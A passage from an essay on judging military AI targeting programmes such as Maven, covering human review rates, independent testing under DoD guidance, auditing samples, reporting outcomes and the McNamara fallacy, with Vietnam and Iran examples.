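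Human review can change which setting is better. Suppose officers catch nine in ten wrong nominations at either setting and reject none of the right ones. On average, 0.6 mistakes get through at the strict setting and 8 at the loose one, and the loose setting is better unless c exceeds about 8.9. This is a good argument for generating more nominations, provided that the quality of review doesn't fall. But officers using the loose setting have more than three times as many nominations to check. If they rush and catch only half of the mistakes, 40 get through, and the strict setting is better once c exceeds about 1.7. The people running a programme should therefore have to show how many mistakes reviewers catch at the faster pace before they get credit for more nominations.

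### Rules for judging a programme

Before a programme begins, its managers should write down how they expect its output to serve the mission. Jahara Matisek and Robert Schafer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, give the example of advisers who train foreign armies. These advisers could replace a count of trained mechanics with a prediction that 18 months of mentoring a logistics battalion will keep more vehicles running. If it doesn't, they may discover that the real obstacle is corruption in the supply chain. A written prediction also makes it easier to spot when officials change the definition of a measure, as they did with the top grade for Afghan units, which was part of the reason the number of top-rated units rose.

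Pentagon guidance supports this approach. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for testable requirements and for testers to join a project early. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends building tests by breaking a mission into its parts. This work takes time, which is awkward for managers who must deploy new models within 30 days of release, and it exposes them to the risk of a clear failure.

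People should not produce the numbers they stand to gain from. Ukraine's outside reviewers reject claims that a brigade might have approved for itself. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies a similar principle to tests of AI. Testers must use an independent dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data, and they may not share it with the developers, which prevents a company from tuning its model to the test.

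The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its choices, because methods for testing them were not mature. Baker argues that Maven uses older image-recognition software for detection. If he is right, the manual's methods still suit the part of the system that finds targets. But independent testers cost money and may understand a system less well than the people who built it.

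Auditors should investigate a random sample of nominations thoroughly, as Pool and colleagues did with hamlet grades, because a quick look at every one may miss errors that need research. With 100 nominations, auditors could estimate the share that were right to within about 10 percentage points. But if one nomination in 200 is a school, there is a 61 percent chance that a sample of 100 will contain no schools at all:

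0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

Auditors should therefore also check every nomination close to a school or hospital. Because of the problem Talbert describes, they should sample the options the software left out.

The Department of Defense manual requires testing to continue while a system is in use, so auditors would have some existing work to build on. Thorough investigations would take experienced analysts away from current operations. Judging the reviewers would also be harder than judging the nominations, because the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes measures of how well people and machines work together as not yet mature.

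Programmes should report outcomes alongside outputs. On the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. Baker writes that the North Vietnamese fooled the sensors with recordings of truck engines. When reconnaissance crews could not find the wrecks, airmen invented a monster, the "Great Laotian Truck Eater", to explain their absence. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

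CNAS (2025) gives a related reason to track outcomes: technical measures may not correlate with performance in operations. The January 2026 AI strategy works against this by making speed a benchmark, although it also requires some measure of mission impact. Outcomes take time and money to establish, and they have many causes. For example, civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, but looser rules for strikes may explain the rise.

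Programs should keep their unrounded scores and show them to the people who act on them. Vietnamese hamlets that were almost equally secure received different letter grades, and the ones with the worse grade came under fire more often. A targeting program could cause the same problem if it nominated everything that scored 0.71 and hid everything that scored 0.69. Baker reports that the software under Maven already attaches confidence measures to its detections, so keeping the scores should take little extra work. The bigger drawback is that busy officers would have more to read and might think the decimals more precise than they are. Showing a range would help correct that impression. The Department of Defense manual has a looser requirement, that testers assess how well people can interpret a model's decisions.

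Commanders also need to revise or retire measures as people adapt to them. *The lethality paradox* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) says that measuring a force's lethality may be "a self-defeating exercise despite its necessity", because troops can learn to meet the standard without becoming more capable. CNAS recommends revising metrics repeatedly, as companies do when they develop AI, and Ukraine already does this with its points. These revisions make it harder to compare results from one year to the next. A command could also drop a measure because it had become embarrassing, as NATO may have done with district control in Afghanistan. Running the old and new measures together for six months, as officials did with HES-70, would make such a motive harder to hide.

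### Objections to the Vietnam precedent

Better measurement would probably not have won the Vietnam War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* says that in Vietnam, Iraq, Afghanistan and Iran, American leaders lacked a strategy for turning military force into a political result. If so, even perfect measures for Maven would not supply that strategy. But bad metrics still did harm in Vietnam, whatever the reason for the final defeat, because bombing guided by rounded hamlet scores strengthened the Viet Cong locally.

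Counts can be more informative in a conventional war. Adolph (2026), in *More Killing Doesn't Mean More Victory*, criticises Hegseth's emphasis on lethality but accepts that killing on an industrial scale helped the United States win the Second World War, when it demanded unconditional surrender. Maginnis (2026), in *Winning the battles, losing the war*, accepts that the early strikes on Iran hit its forces hard. A count is most useful when the enemy has a limited stock of something, cannot replace it quickly and needs it to keep fighting. Iran's large warships meet these conditions much better than its missile tunnels, so a count of ships sunk is more informative than a total that combines ships, tunnels and radars. Neither figure can show whether Iran's government will give in.

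Unaided judgement can also be unreliable, though critics of metrics sometimes write as though it were the safer alternative. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely various statements about international affairs were to be true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 58 percent of the time. The officials were especially prone to believing false statements. If officers were equally overconfident about targets, 60 nominations that they considered 90 percent certain would include about 25 mistakes instead of 6.

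Officers who study a target for days may do better than the officials Friedman surveyed, who answered quickly. Two minutes of training noticeably reduced those officials' overconfidence, and this was possible only because someone had put numbers on their judgements and checked them. Matisek and Schafer want the military to give experienced advisers' written observations the same weight as quantitative indicators. Advisers could add a probability to each important prediction so that headquarters could learn whose judgement to trust.

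Officials can also use the phrase "McNamara fallacy" to dismiss any measurement they dislike. The Defense Department did something similar when it cited Vietnam as a reason not to count enemy dead. Matisek and Schafer come close to this when they treat a 2025 inspector general's demand for quantifiable proof as a sign of "measurement obsession". Yet their own article relies on inspectors' reports for evidence of failure in Afghanistan and Iraq.

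Other writers worry that the Pentagon measures too little. Carol Kuntz, in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), found no indication that the department had common metrics for the accuracy of its algorithms. Van Roo, in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, argues that refusing to measure whether AI can prevent another Minab would also lead to civilian deaths. He is right that critics cannot assume they know whether it can. A fair test would count the mistakes that AI prevented as well as those it caused, using the same standard of proof for both.

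Someone who accuses a military AI programme of the McNamara fallacy should be able to name something important its managers have ignored and explain how considering it would change their decision. If the managers count target nominations, they might be ignoring the 80 wrong ones at the loose setting, which would take more measurement to find.
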